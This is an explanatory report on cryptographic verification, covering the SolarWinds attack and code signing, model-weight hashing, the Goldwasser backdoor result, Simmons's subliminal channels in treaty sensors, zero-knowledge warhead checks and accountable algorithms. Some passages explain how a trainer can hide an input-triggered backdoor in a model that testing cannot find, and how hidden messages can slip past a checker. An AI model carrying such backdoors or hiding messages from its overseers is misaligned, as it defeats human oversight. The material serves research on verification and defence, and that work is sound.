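The intruders had broken into the system that turns source code, which programmers write and read, into the finished program. The source code itself was clean, according to SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), the company's report to the American financial regulator. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* describes evidence that the intruders were practising as early as October 2019 by inserting code that did nothing. The backdoor they eventually added had almost 4,000 lines. SolarWinds then signed the harmful file with its legitimate certificate, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat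 Compromise of Government Agencies*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

SolarWinds released the affected updates between March and June 2020. It believed fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed one. It later estimated that the intruders had gone on to compromise fewer than 100 of them, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence in November 2020, about eight months after the first bad update.

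The signature was correct this time, because the update did come from SolarWinds and nobody had changed it on its way to the customers. Protecting the signing key better would have made no difference, since the intruders never needed to steal it. The customers' computers had checked everything a signature can establish, and the program was still harmful.

The signatures were still useful. Microsoft's analysts reasoned from the valid signature that the attackers had probably got into SolarWinds's own development or distribution process. Without the signature, investigators would also have had to suspect every server and network between SolarWinds and its customers. Signing also made the attack harder, because someone who controls only a download server cannot alter a signed update unnoticed. Once analysts had the hashes of the bad files, customers could search their machines for exactly those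 files.

A signing certificate can also be revoked, although this can be slow and can affect sound software too. SolarWinds had the certificate revoked on 8 March 2021, nearly three months after the attack became public. Operating systems then refused new installations of anything signed with it, but many existing copies could keep running, according to SolarWinds' *New Digital Code-Signing Certificate* (2021). The company had signed many unaffected products with the same certificate, so it had to rebuild and re-sign those too, and customers had to install the new versions.

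### What engineers added

Fred Cohen, who studied computer viruses in the 1980s, proved that no program can correctly sort every program into viruses and non-viruses. He imagined a program that runs a supposedly perfect detector on itself. The program spreads if the detector reports no virus and does nothing otherwise, so the detector is wrong either way. Imperfect detectors can still be very useful, but engineers have to combine them with other safeguards. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding*, an article on software signing, makes the general point that practitioners often prefer to combine techniques that cover different properties.

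In code review, a second programmer reads each change before the publisher accepts it. This catches many mistakes and some sabotage. At SolarWinds, however, a reviewer reading the stored source code would not have found the backdoor, because the intruders added it later.

Reproducible builds address that problem. The publisher ensures that the same source code always yields exactly the same file, which means keeping things like the build date and time out of it. Several people then build the program on separate machines and compare hashes. If SolarWinds had done this with a second, uncompromised build system, the backdoor would have made the hashes differ. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has been working towards reproducible builds since 2013. Outsiders can't use the method on a program whose source code is secret. It also can't detect sabotage in the source itself, since every build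 would then contain it.

Public logs of signatures would have helped more against Stuxnet than against the SolarWinds attack. They work like the certificate logs that followed the DigiNotar breach. If every signature had to appear in a log, Realtek could have noticed a signature it hadn't made. SolarWinds would have seen only an entry for its own update, which it was expecting.

Testing comes closest to showing what a program does, but the SolarWinds attackers had planned for it. Their backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation, so a tester who tried the update for a few days would have seen ordinary network software. Microsoft's analysts found that the backdoor also shut itself down if the computer seemed to be on a test network or to belong to SolarWinds.

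In May 2021 President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity, partly in response to the SolarWinds attack, according to GAO. The government has since set standards for how its software suppliers develop their products. Authenticode was already 25 years old when the order was issued, so in this field the technology came long before the rules.

### The hash of a model

An AI company can hash and sign a file of model weights like any other file. At a gigabyte per second, hashing a 500-gigabyte model takes a little over eight minutes. The hash identifies the model but doesn't show whether the model is safe to use, just as SolarWinds' signature didn't show whether its update was safe to install.

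The hash doesn't show how much a model has changed, either. Storing the weights in a slightly different number format gives a new hash, though the model may behave almost exactly as before. A little extra training also gives a new hash, but that training might have removed the model's refusal to help with weapons. With ordinary software, an engineer who finds two different hashes can open both versions and read the differences. Microsoft's analysts did something like this with the SolarWinds file, finding the few lines that started the backdoor and listing the commands it would accept, such as writing a file or restarting the computer.

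Nobody can read a large model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, with names and comments that explain what each piece is for. Training produces weights by adjusting billions of numbers until the model does better at its task, and no step makes those numbers easy for a person to follow. An ability may depend on a great many numbers, each of which may also play a part in many other abilities. Researchers can trace some behaviour to patterns inside a model, but they cannot produce a full list of what it will do.

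In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer could use a digital signature scheme to hide a backdoor in a model. The altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, which only the trainer can make. If the signature scheme is secure, someone testing the model by sending it inputs has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. For some simple kinds of model, they proved that a backdoor can be hidden even from someone who has all the weights, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. These results rule out any general promise that enough testing or inspecting the weights will find backdoors, though they don't show that real models contain such backdoors or that every backdoor is this well hidden.

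The other software safeguards vary in how well they apply to AI models. A company could easily enter the hash of every model it releases in a public log, but reproducing a build would mean repeating the training, which costs many millions of dollars for the largest models. A company that runs a model on its own machines can withdraw it in an afternoon, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

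Code signing also requires the user to have the file, because the user's computer computes the hash itself in step 4. A customer of an AI service receives only a reply, so they can't check the model's weights against a published hash.

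## Sensors and warheads: cryptography in arms control

A government that signs an arms control treaty is much like the customer of an AI service. Both receive information about something that its owner won't let them inspect. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, began working on this problem around 1970, and by the 1980s they were solving it with public-key cryptography. Their task was easier because treaties defined what was forbidden and instruments could measure it.

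### Listening for nuclear tests

Seismometers can detect the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion. They work best close to the explosion, so negotiators discussed letting each country put sensors on the other's territory. The country receiving the data (the monitor) might get a forged recording that hid an explosion, and the country where the sensor stood (the host) might find that it had let in a spying device. Encrypting the data would make the host's problem worse, because it couldn't read what was leaving its territory, but sending the data unprotected would let the host forge it.

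Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, studied a way to meet both demands, which he called authentication without secrecy. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example with 48-bit readings. The sensor adds sixteen zeros to the end of each reading and encrypts all 64 bits. The monitor decrypts the result and accepts it only if it ends in sixteen zeros. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages are acceptable, and they are scattered as if at random, so a host that makes up a message has one chance in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, of producing an acceptable one.

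With a cipher like DES, a host that has the key in advance can forge messages. If it gets the key only after each message has gone out, it has to trust the monitor in the meantime. With public-key cryptography, the sensor encrypts with a secret key and the host holds only the matching decryption key, so the host can read every message before passing it on but can't forge one. Digital signatures work on the same principle.

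### The subliminal channel

Simmons then discovered that a sensor could send the monitor hidden information in messages that passed the host's check. He called this a subliminal channel. The sensor's builders could give it two secret keys instead of one, and design the cipher so that a reading encrypted with either key decrypts to the same thing. The sensor would use one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host would decrypt the message, find an ordinary seismic reading and let it through. The monitor, knowing both secret keys, could encrypt the reading with each and see which version had arrived.

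In this version, each hidden bit removes one bit of protection against forgery. Hiding one bit raises the host's chance of a successful forgery from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 32,768. But Simmons found that some digital signatures could carry a hidden message as long as the visible one without this loss of protection. One was a scheme by Taher ElGamal that uses the same arithmetic as a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The earlier example of that exchange used the prime 23, the base 5, Alice's secret 6 and her public number 8. A sensor with Alice's keys could sign the reading 9 as follows.

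1. The sensor picks a number that is supposed to be random, say 7. It computes 5⁷, which leaves a remainder of 17 after division by 23. This is the first half of the signature.
2. It finds the second half, y, by solving 9 = 6 × 17 + 7 × y, using remainders after division by 22. The solution is 15.
3. The host checks that 8¹⁷ × 17¹⁵ and 5⁹ leave the same remainder after division by 23. Both leave 11, so the signature is valid.
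4. The monitor knows the secret 6. It puts the reading and the signature into the equation from step 2, solves for the one number it doesn't know, and gets 7.

The 7 is the hidden message. An honest sensor would have used a random number in its place, and the signature would have looked just as valid to the host. With large numbers, the host would have to break the signature scheme to recover the message.

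The discovery came out of a plan to count missiles. According to Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, the United States was considering a way in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that the Americans couldn't forge. Ten hidden bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so a small subliminal channel could have revealed the missiles' locations. Some details are uncertain. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018), a reader with knowledge of Cold War missiles doubted the background story, and the National Security Agency thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice.

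*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed a remedy that involves the host in the exchange. The sensor proves that a message is genuine by answering random questions from the monitor. The host relays these answers after mixing in its own random numbers. The monitor can still tell that only the real sensor could have answered, but the mixing destroys any pattern the sensor put in its answers. The host doesn't need the secret key for this, so it still can't forge messages. A sensor could also signal by sending its messages slightly early or late, which Desmedt left to a separate technique that Simmons had already described.

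### A working network

By 1988 Simmons thought the main problem was solved. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a system in which two or more parties each contribute an authentication device and the data pass through all of them. Each party has to trust only its own device, and nobody can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties conspire. Everyone can read all the data at any time. The parties can also use the system to convince outsiders that the data are authentic, which matters when one country accuses another of cheating.

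Sandia's engineers turned such ideas into equipment. Draelos's *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* describes a module from 1992 that signed treaty data using the US government's new Digital Signature Standard. That standard is closely related to ElGamal's scheme, and its signatures can also carry hidden messages.

In 1996 countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. That year, a Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at every critical monitoring station. Treaties with many members need public-key authentication more than treaties between two countries do. If all the members checked the data with one shared secret key, any of them could also use it to forge data, and nobody could prove who had done it. Someone also has to create,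 distribute and cancel the keys. Craft proposed rules for this a year later in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*.

The treaty provides for a network of 337 stations to detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive material. Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual*, written for the company's seismic equipment, describes how a small cryptographic device signs each block of data with a key that stays inside the hardware. According to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), the data centre in Vienna checks the signatures and, if one fails, doesn't use that data to detect explosions. Stations also have to verify signatures on the commands they receive, so that an outsider can't switch a sensor into calibration mode during a nuclear test.

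A valid signature doesn't show that the seismometer was working properly or that nobody had tampered with it before the device signed the reading. The network therefore keeps the equipment in locked vaults or buildings, and switches send an alert when someone opens one. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from other stations. A country that altered one station's data to hide a large explosion would have to explain why other stations had recorded it.

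The treaty has not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In April 2026 the organisation responsible for the network was still a Preparatory Commission, according to a request for bids from the CTBTO (2026). The network operates anyway, and that month the organisation was due to teach station operators how to generate keys and install certificates, according to CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

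So cryptography could be useful even when a rule wasn't legally binding. The rule had to be specific enough for engineers to know what to measure, and countries had to be willing to pay for the measurement. Operators of seismic networks have been less careful when no suspicious treaty members rely on the data, and the computation that signatures require can't explain the difference. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that a Greek team could interrupt and falsify data from networked seismic sensors.

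### Recognising a warhead without looking inside

Treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors could verify compliance by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. Counting these doesn't work for warheads in storage. If a future treaty requires countries to dismantle stored warheads, inspectors will need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, not a dummy. The host country can't let them look inside, because they would learn how to build a warhead.

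Before 2012, most proposals relied on an information barrier, a machine that measures the object, analyses the secret data internally and shows only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the light is accurate. The host would probably insist on supplying the machine. Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out that the host could then hide a switch in the machine's hardware or software.

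Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, mentioned over lunch to his colleague David Dobkin, a computer scientist, that he wanted to verify warheads without learning anything about them. Dobkin told him that computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof. Glaser's reading on the subject led him to the cryptographer Boaz Barak. Glaser, Barak and Goldston presented a first version of the method in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* in 2012, 27 years after the invention of zero-knowledge proofs. The idea Glaser needed was well known in another department of his own university, which is good evidence that, at least in arms control, the delay arose because few people knew both fields.

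The three published the better-known version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The protocol compares an item with a reference that the inspector already accepts as a real warhead. A beam of neutrons passes through each item into a grid of detectors behind it. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. The bubbles stay and add up over several exposures, so the detectors store a count without electronics.

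Normally this would produce an image of the warhead's insides, which the host wants to hide. The host therefore privately preloads the detectors with the complement of the reference item's image. Each detector starts with enough bubbles to reach an agreed maximum once the reference item's image is added.

The simulations use a maximum of 5,000 bubbles per detector. If the reference item lets through enough neutrons to make 1,800 bubbles in one detector, the host preloads that detector with 3,200. A genuine item adds about 1,800, so the inspector counts about 5,000. Every other detector also shows about 5,000, so the image is flat. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 2,300 bubbles, the total is about 5,500, and the inspector sees that something is wrong.

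The random variation in the count must not reveal anything either. Such a count typically varies by about its square root, which is 71 for a count of 5,000. If the host could put exactly 3,200 bubbles in the detector, only the other 1,800 would vary, and the spread would be about 42. An inspector with many readings could work out the secret number from that spread. The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons too, so it varies in the same way. The total then has a spread of about 71, however the 5,000 is split between preload and item. An empty detector exposed to the full beam would give the same results with no warhead present, so the inspector learns nothing she couldn't have produced herself.

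A dishonest host could prepare a preload to match the fake. In the example, a preload of 2,700 bubbles plus the fake's 2,300 would also total 5,000. To prevent this, the inspector randomly chooses which preload goes with which item. Suppose there are two items, the reference and the fake, and any mismatch is clearly visible.

- If the host makes both preloads for the reference item, the fake always fails.
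- If it makes both for the fake, the reference item always fails.
- If it makes one for each, it escapes only when the inspector happens to pair them correctly, which has a probability of 1/2. When she pairs them the other way, she sees 5,500 for the fake and 4,500 for the reference item.

The host therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of escaping detection in one round. If the procedure is repeated with new preloads and a new random choice each time, the host's chance of escaping k rounds is at most (1/2)ᵏ. The probability of catching the host is then at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 50% after one round, 96.9% after five and 99.9% after ten.

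Testing many items at once reduces the need to repeat the test. Philippe, Barak and Glaser give the example of comparing 25 items with one reference item, using 26 preloads. If one item is a fake and the host has made one preload to match it, the inspector has a 1 in 26 chance of pairing the two, so she catches the host about 96% of the time in a single round.

### The experiment with metal cubes

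*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the measurement at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead. The researchers fired neutrons at the cubes from one direction and at one energy, and used a single row of seven detectors.

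The team worked out the preloads from ten images of the reference pattern. Then they tested an identical pattern and four altered ones, ten times each. They aimed for about 120 bubbles per detector in each run, because with more than that, bubbles hide one another in photographs. They added the ten runs together, for a maximum of 1,191 bubbles per detector. For each pattern they calculated a P value, the probability that a genuine item would give readings at least as far from flat as the ones they saw.

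| Pattern under the hood | P value |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ or less |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The identical pattern gave a flat reading within the expected noise, and the first three alterations were obvious. An inspector who rejects items with a P value below 0.05 would have caught the last alteration, but she would also reject one genuine item in twenty. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, she would have accepted the fake. More bubbles or repeated tests would make such a fake easier to detect.

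Noise also weakens the guarantee from random pairing. Philippe and colleagues calculate that with ten items and a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, a cheating host could escape detection 19% of the time. The host has a 10% chance of a lucky pairing, and the inspector misses the mismatch in a tenth of the remaining 90% of cases, which adds 9%.

The experiment showed that preloading can hide a simple object's structure while revealing most changes to it. It didn't involve plutonium or uranium, and nobody played a host trying to fool an inspector. Evidence about more realistic objects comes from computer simulations. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), Glaser and Goldston's slides for a talk at Los Alamos, includes a simulation in which the host removes 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from a test object. The slides also describe a proposed second test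 that uses slower neutrons to tell weapon-grade plutonium from a less pure kind.

### Why no treaty has used it

No treaty has yet required inspectors to authenticate individual warheads. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited deployed weapons, and its terms barred extension past February 2026. Interviewed in 2015 for Davinroy's article *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, which has the same title as the paper, Goldston said the team had enough money to develop the idea but didn't expect to test it on a deployed warhead within five years. He expected politicians to ignore the work for a long time and then suddenly ask what was ready.

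The method also has practical problems. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, reports the views of a panel at Sandia that included experts in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control. A computer can repeat a digital proof many times in seconds, but a measurement on a warhead might take tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements on each object.

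Failed tests worried the panel more. If the item isn't lined up exactly with the preload, the edges of its parts show up in the image. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the detectors contain only the preload, which reveals the whole image in negative. Either accident could expose an honest host's secrets. Glaser told Davinroy that the risk of exposure would deter cheating, which is reasonable, but the risk may also deter honest countries from taking part. Before she trusts the equipment, the inspector will also want to see it reject a fake, and that test could expose part of the preload.

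As a possible fix, the panel suggested combining the detectors before counting so that nobody knows which reading came from where. Glaser and Goldston proposed a physical form of commitment, in which the parties photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped. The host then checks the detectors in private and, if it finds nothing secret, releases them to the inspector, who can compare them with the film. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes detectors that an inspector can recognise as her own from the way they scatter laser light. As of 2023, the field still had not settled on a complete method, according to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*.

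### What the two sides must agree on first

The protocol can show that an item matches the reference item, but not that the reference item is a warhead. Marleau and colleagues note that without separate proof of this, every item could pass because they are all identical empty containers. One answer is to take the reference from a place where a dummy would be useless. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, which uses a rival technique, proposes that inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and pick a weapon at random. Both countries then have to keep that weapon under seal and in joint custody, because a host that could swap the reference could defeat every later test.

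They also have to agree that the measurement identifies the object. If two different designs could produce the same neutron images, a flat reading would prove very little. In his 1988 article, Simmons similarly assumed that the sensors were suitable and dealt only with tampering with the data. Physicists can at least test such assumptions by building or simulating objects and seeing whether the instruments can tell them apart. In later proposals for AI treaties, the intended equivalent of such a measurement was the amount of computing power a company uses for training.

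Even with a perfect reference and measurement, inspectors can test only the items the host declares. Glaser and Goldston's slides list the search for undeclared warheads as a separate and very important problem, which their protocol doesn't address.

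## The first proposals for checking automated decisions

One of the first full proposals for checking automated decisions with cryptography appeared in a law journal. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) tried their method on an American visa lottery. The lottery was a good test case because Congress had already written down the rule for running it, and the State Department had recently broken that rule by accident.

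### The visa lottery of 2011

The diversity visa lottery offers about 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The State Department groups applicants by region, has a computer put each group in random order, and takes as many names as it needs from the top of each list. For the 2012 programme it received almost 15 million applications, according to the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court. It posted the results on 1 May 2011 and shut the website four days later, after people complained that almost all the winners had applied on the first two days of the entry period. By then about 22,000 winners had seen their results.

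The department's deputy inspector general investigated and reported in *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (Geisel, 2011) that managers had dropped a commercial statistics program that had worked for years and asked a contractor to write a replacement. The new program had a coding error, and 98% of the people it selected had applied on the first two days. The contractor had tested whether the number of places was correct for each region and in total, but not whether the order was random. The department cancelled the results and ran the lottery again. A court dismissed a lawsuit by people who had lost their places.

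Even when the visa lottery works properly, applicants can't verify that it did. Kroll and colleagues write that some suspect the US government of choosing its favourites, and that winners may face reprisals at home from people who think the winners earned their visas by collaborating with American agencies. Publishing all the applications would expose everyone who applied. Publishing only numbered entries wouldn't help much, because an official could assign a winning number to a friend afterwards. The software also took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could run it again and get the same winners.

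### Committing to the rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues proposed that the department should bind itself before it knew who would win. In outline, the lottery would run like this:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its software in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
2. When entries close, it publishes a commitment to all the applications.
3. It obtains a random number, the seed, by a method that nobody can steer.
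4. It runs the software on the applications and the seed, and announces the winners.
5. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications with that seed, produces those winners.

The same design works for other decisions. An agency commits to its rule, the facts of a case and the outcome, then proves that applying the rule to those facts gives that outcome. All three can stay secret. If somebody challenges the decision, a court can order the agency to open the commitments and check that the contents match them. Without the proof, an agency could publish a meaningless number in place of a commitment, and nobody would find out until a court ordered the agency to open it.

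The seed must be chosen carefully because it affects who wins the lottery. Suppose five people compete for two places and their applications hash to 12, 35, 58, 71 and 90. The software multiplies each hash by the seed, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The applicants with the two lowest remainders win. With a seed of 44, the remainders are 43, 85, 30, 20 and 80, so the third and fourth applicants win. An official whose friend is the first applicant would prefer a seed of 45, which gives remainders of 55, 23, 88, 91 and 73, so the friend wins the second place.

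To prevent this, the department can commit to its own number, say 30, before anyone applies. After entries close, an outside organisation draws another number in public, say 14. The department then reveals its 30, and the seed is the sum, 44. The department couldn't have known about the 14 when it chose, and the outside organisation couldn't see the 30. Kroll and colleagues suggest mixing in numbers from the applicants too, so that more people have a reason to trust the result. They mention a real case of rigging, in which an employee of an American lottery association put software on the machine that drew the numbers and then bought winning tickets.

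### The same rule for everyone, fair or not

Judging from its design, this scheme probably would not have caught the 2011 error by itself. If the department had committed to the faulty program, the proof would have correctly shown that this program chose the winners. Kroll and colleagues wanted an oversight body to compare the software with the law, and their design would have helped by letting that body repeat the draw exactly. In 2011, applicants noticed the problem by comparing the dates on which the winners had applied.

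The scheme does ensure that the department applies one rule to everyone and cannot change it after seeing who has applied. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. They give the example of a corrupt tax authority that picks the people it wants to audit and then writes a rule that selects them. It couldn't do this if it had to commit to the rule before the tax returns arrived.

A dishonest department could still enter invented applicants and give their places to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this and point to research on electronic voting for ways to prevent it.

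The scheme also does not show that the rule is fair. A proof can include some tests of fairness. For instance, the software can make each decision again with the applicant's gender reversed and prove that the result is the same. But an employer's rule could pass this test and still disadvantage women by favouring people who stay a long time in each job, since some women leave jobs to have children. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the article, Kim (2017) argues that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discrimination. Kroll and colleagues largely agree. They leave policymakers to decide what counts as fair, and offer to prove only properties that somebody has defined.

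Machine learning makes this harder because an auditor can't read a learned rule the way she reads source code. An agency could still commit to the learned rule and prove that it used the same rule for everyone, but the auditor would have much less to compare with the law.

The lottery helps separate the five explanations for the delay. A rule existed, and a mathematician can specify "put these names in random order". Full zero-knowledge proofs for 15 million applications would have taken a lot of computation, and Kroll and colleagues warn that their methods can be inefficient for some uses. Commitments and a public seed would have taken very little. If each application held four kilobytes of text, a computer hashing a gigabyte a second would finish in about a minute. The remaining explanations are that nobody was entitled to a proof and that too few people knew one was possible. Geisel's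 recommendations fit this reading. He sensibly asked for proper testing, a written plan, reviews afterwards and one office in charge, but none of these would have given applicants a way to check the draw.

### Encrypting the network itself

The next proposal came from Andrew Trask, a programmer worried about superintelligence who later became a doctoral student at Oxford. In March 2017 he published a tutorial called "Building Safe A.I." under the name iamtrask (2017). He wanted people to be able to build a very capable AI system without letting it act on the world or letting anyone steal it. He proposed encrypting the neural network so that it could still learn, but only someone with the key could read its outputs.

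This requires homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers that it cannot read. RSA allows this for multiplication, as the small example from the history of web encryption shows. With that example's public numbers, 33 and 3, the message 4 encrypts to 31 and the message 2 encrypts to 8. Someone without the secret key can multiply the encrypted numbers, 31 × 8 = 248, and keep the remainder after division by 33, which is 17. The key's owner decrypts 17 and gets 8, which is 4 × 2.

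Neural networks need both addition and multiplication. In 2009, Craig Gentry found the first encryption scheme that allows any computation on encrypted data. Networks also use some curved functions, which Trask replaced with approximations built from addition and multiplication. He tested the method on a tiny network that learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It processed about two reviews a second and, after roughly a thousand, had classified 76% correctly.

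Trask acknowledged that schemes allowing any computation were "incredibly slow", so he used a simpler one that he thought might be less secure. The safety argument has a bigger gap, because encryption doesn't help people decide whether to trust the network's answers. Anyone who wants a cancer cure from an encrypted network has to decrypt its answer and then make that decision. Encryption also gives outsiders no evidence about how the owner trained the network or what it does.

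His commercial argument was stronger. A company could send an encrypted network to someone with valuable data, train it there, and take it back. This would keep the network secret while the data stayed with its owner.

### Private machine learning

Other researchers were already combining cryptography with machine learning for commercial reasons. *CryptoNets* (2016) describes a network that makes predictions from encrypted data, so a hospital, for instance, could use a cloud service without revealing patient records. Trask's tutorial mentions a hedge fund that gave out encrypted financial data and invited strangers to use it to predict the stock market.

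A month after the tutorial, Dahl (2017) tried the same thing in *Private Deep Learning with MPC*, using secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate together on data that none of them can read. In a simple version, one hospital has 7 patients with a disease and another has 9. The first splits its 7 into 15, 20 and 18, which add up to 53 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 23. The second splits its 9 into 4, 11 and 17, which add up to 32 and leave a remainder of 9. Each of three computers gets one number from each hospital and adds the two. Their totals are 19, 31 and 35, which add up to 85 and leave a remainder of 16, the correct number of patients. The first two numbers in each split are random and the third is chosen to give the right remainder, so no single computer learns anything about either hospital.

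If one of the three computers reports a wrong total, though, the answer will be wrong, and this simple version has no way to detect the error. Many systems for private machine learning accepted a similar weakness. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) let several participants train a network together while protecting their data from an "honest-but-curious" server, one that does the calculations it is supposed to do but tries to learn what it can from them. A regulator worries instead that the company might not have done the calculation it claims. More elaborate methods can protect against both problems, but they need more computing resources.

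The field stayed focused on data, probably because hospitals, cloud companies and hedge funds had data to protect and money to spend on it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies in AI, still defines them as tools for collecting and processing data while preserving privacy. The explanation about money and demand is inferred from the uses the survey describes, and the survey did not measure it.

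### Claims that outsiders can check

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way of telling whether the companies followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers make claims specific enough for other people to test. It called these "verifiable claims", meaning that evidence could make them more or less likely, not that they had to be proved mathematically.

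"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes ten recommendations, only some of which involve cryptography. They include outside audits, rewards for finding faults, shared reports of accidents and more computing power for universities. Three are more relevant to this report: logs that record each step in building and running a system, machine learning on protected data, and AI chips with better security features. The paper suggests that encrypted computation could let a company share a sensitive model with an auditor without revealing it. It also describes how attestation could assure a customer that a cloud service was not secretly running a weaker model than advertised. Anthropic released its proof system for the same problem six years later.

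Brundage and colleagues note that there were no common standards for comparing private machine learning methods. Typical AI developers didn't have the skills to use these methods, so adoption had mostly been limited to large technology companies with experts in both machine learning and cryptography. Open-source projects could have made the tools easier to use, but some lacked stable funding. They add in a footnote that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

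*A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) addressed the more basic problem that people working on AI policy did not know what the new cryptography could do. It explains blockchains and methods of computing on confidential data to readers with no mathematics. An earlier version (Garfinkel, 2017) makes eight speculative predictions about the technology's long-term effects. One is that countries and companies might be able to show they are keeping an agreement without letting inspectors see everything. Garfinkel thought it too early to say that any of these technologies would matter as much as earlier cryptography had, partly because many were still slow and hard to use. The survey reached its intended readers, since TYPE III AUDIO lists it among the readings for a course on AI governance.

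*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins et al., 2023) connected privacy tools to questions of AI governance. It starts from the problem that sharing one piece of information often means sharing others with it. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address, and covering these up would make the proof worthless. An AI company has the same problem with an auditor, who needs to know a few facts about a model but would normally have to see all of it. A trusted third party could inspect everything and report only those facts, but somebody would then have to oversee the third party.

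"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" divides its solution into five parts. The first two prevent the people processing the data from reading it and the people who get the result from working backwards to the data. The next two verify where the data came from and whether the computation was done correctly. The last determines who may change the arrangement. Private machine learning was of limited use to regulators because most of that work dealt with the first two parts.

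Bluemke and colleagues give a public register of audited models as an example of a check on the computation. A company building an app for schoolchildren could confirm that the model answering its questions was the version auditors had approved for children. They thought the tools for this were still immature. No general-purpose software existed, and they feared that each auditing company would build its own incompatible system. They wanted open standards like those of the internet.

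### Who knew both fields, and who paid

Kroll had worked out the technical side in a 2015 computer science dissertation at Princeton. His six co-authors included Edward Felten, a professor of computer science and public affairs, Joel Reidenberg, a law professor, and two members of the consultancy Upturn. They took the idea to lawyers. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) wrote a summary with the same title for a conference at Yale Law School, and the full article's acknowledgments list participants at a meeting of privacy law scholars in Berkeley and another at New York University's law school. This made sense because lawyers could change the rules that agencies follow, though few of them could have built the system.

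The later works depended on a small group of people, some of whom knew both cryptography and AI governance. Trask and Emma Bluemke co-wrote both the 2020 report, which had 59 authors, and the 2023 paper, which had four, including Ben Garfinkel. A conference biography describes Trask as a doctoral student at Oxford and a member of OpenMined, an open-source project that makes tools for private machine learning. The 2020 report's other contributors included an engineer from Intel and Ben Laurie of Google, who had written about the public logs that now expose false web certificates.

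Citations are weaker evidence, because an author may know a work and not cite it. Policy writers certainly cited cryptographers. Bluemke and colleagues, for example, cite the original work on zero-knowledge proofs, but not *Accountable Algorithms*, which had proposed using such proofs to check secret decisions six years earlier. They may not have come across it, since it was in a law journal. But they don't cite the 2020 report either, and two of them had helped to write it.

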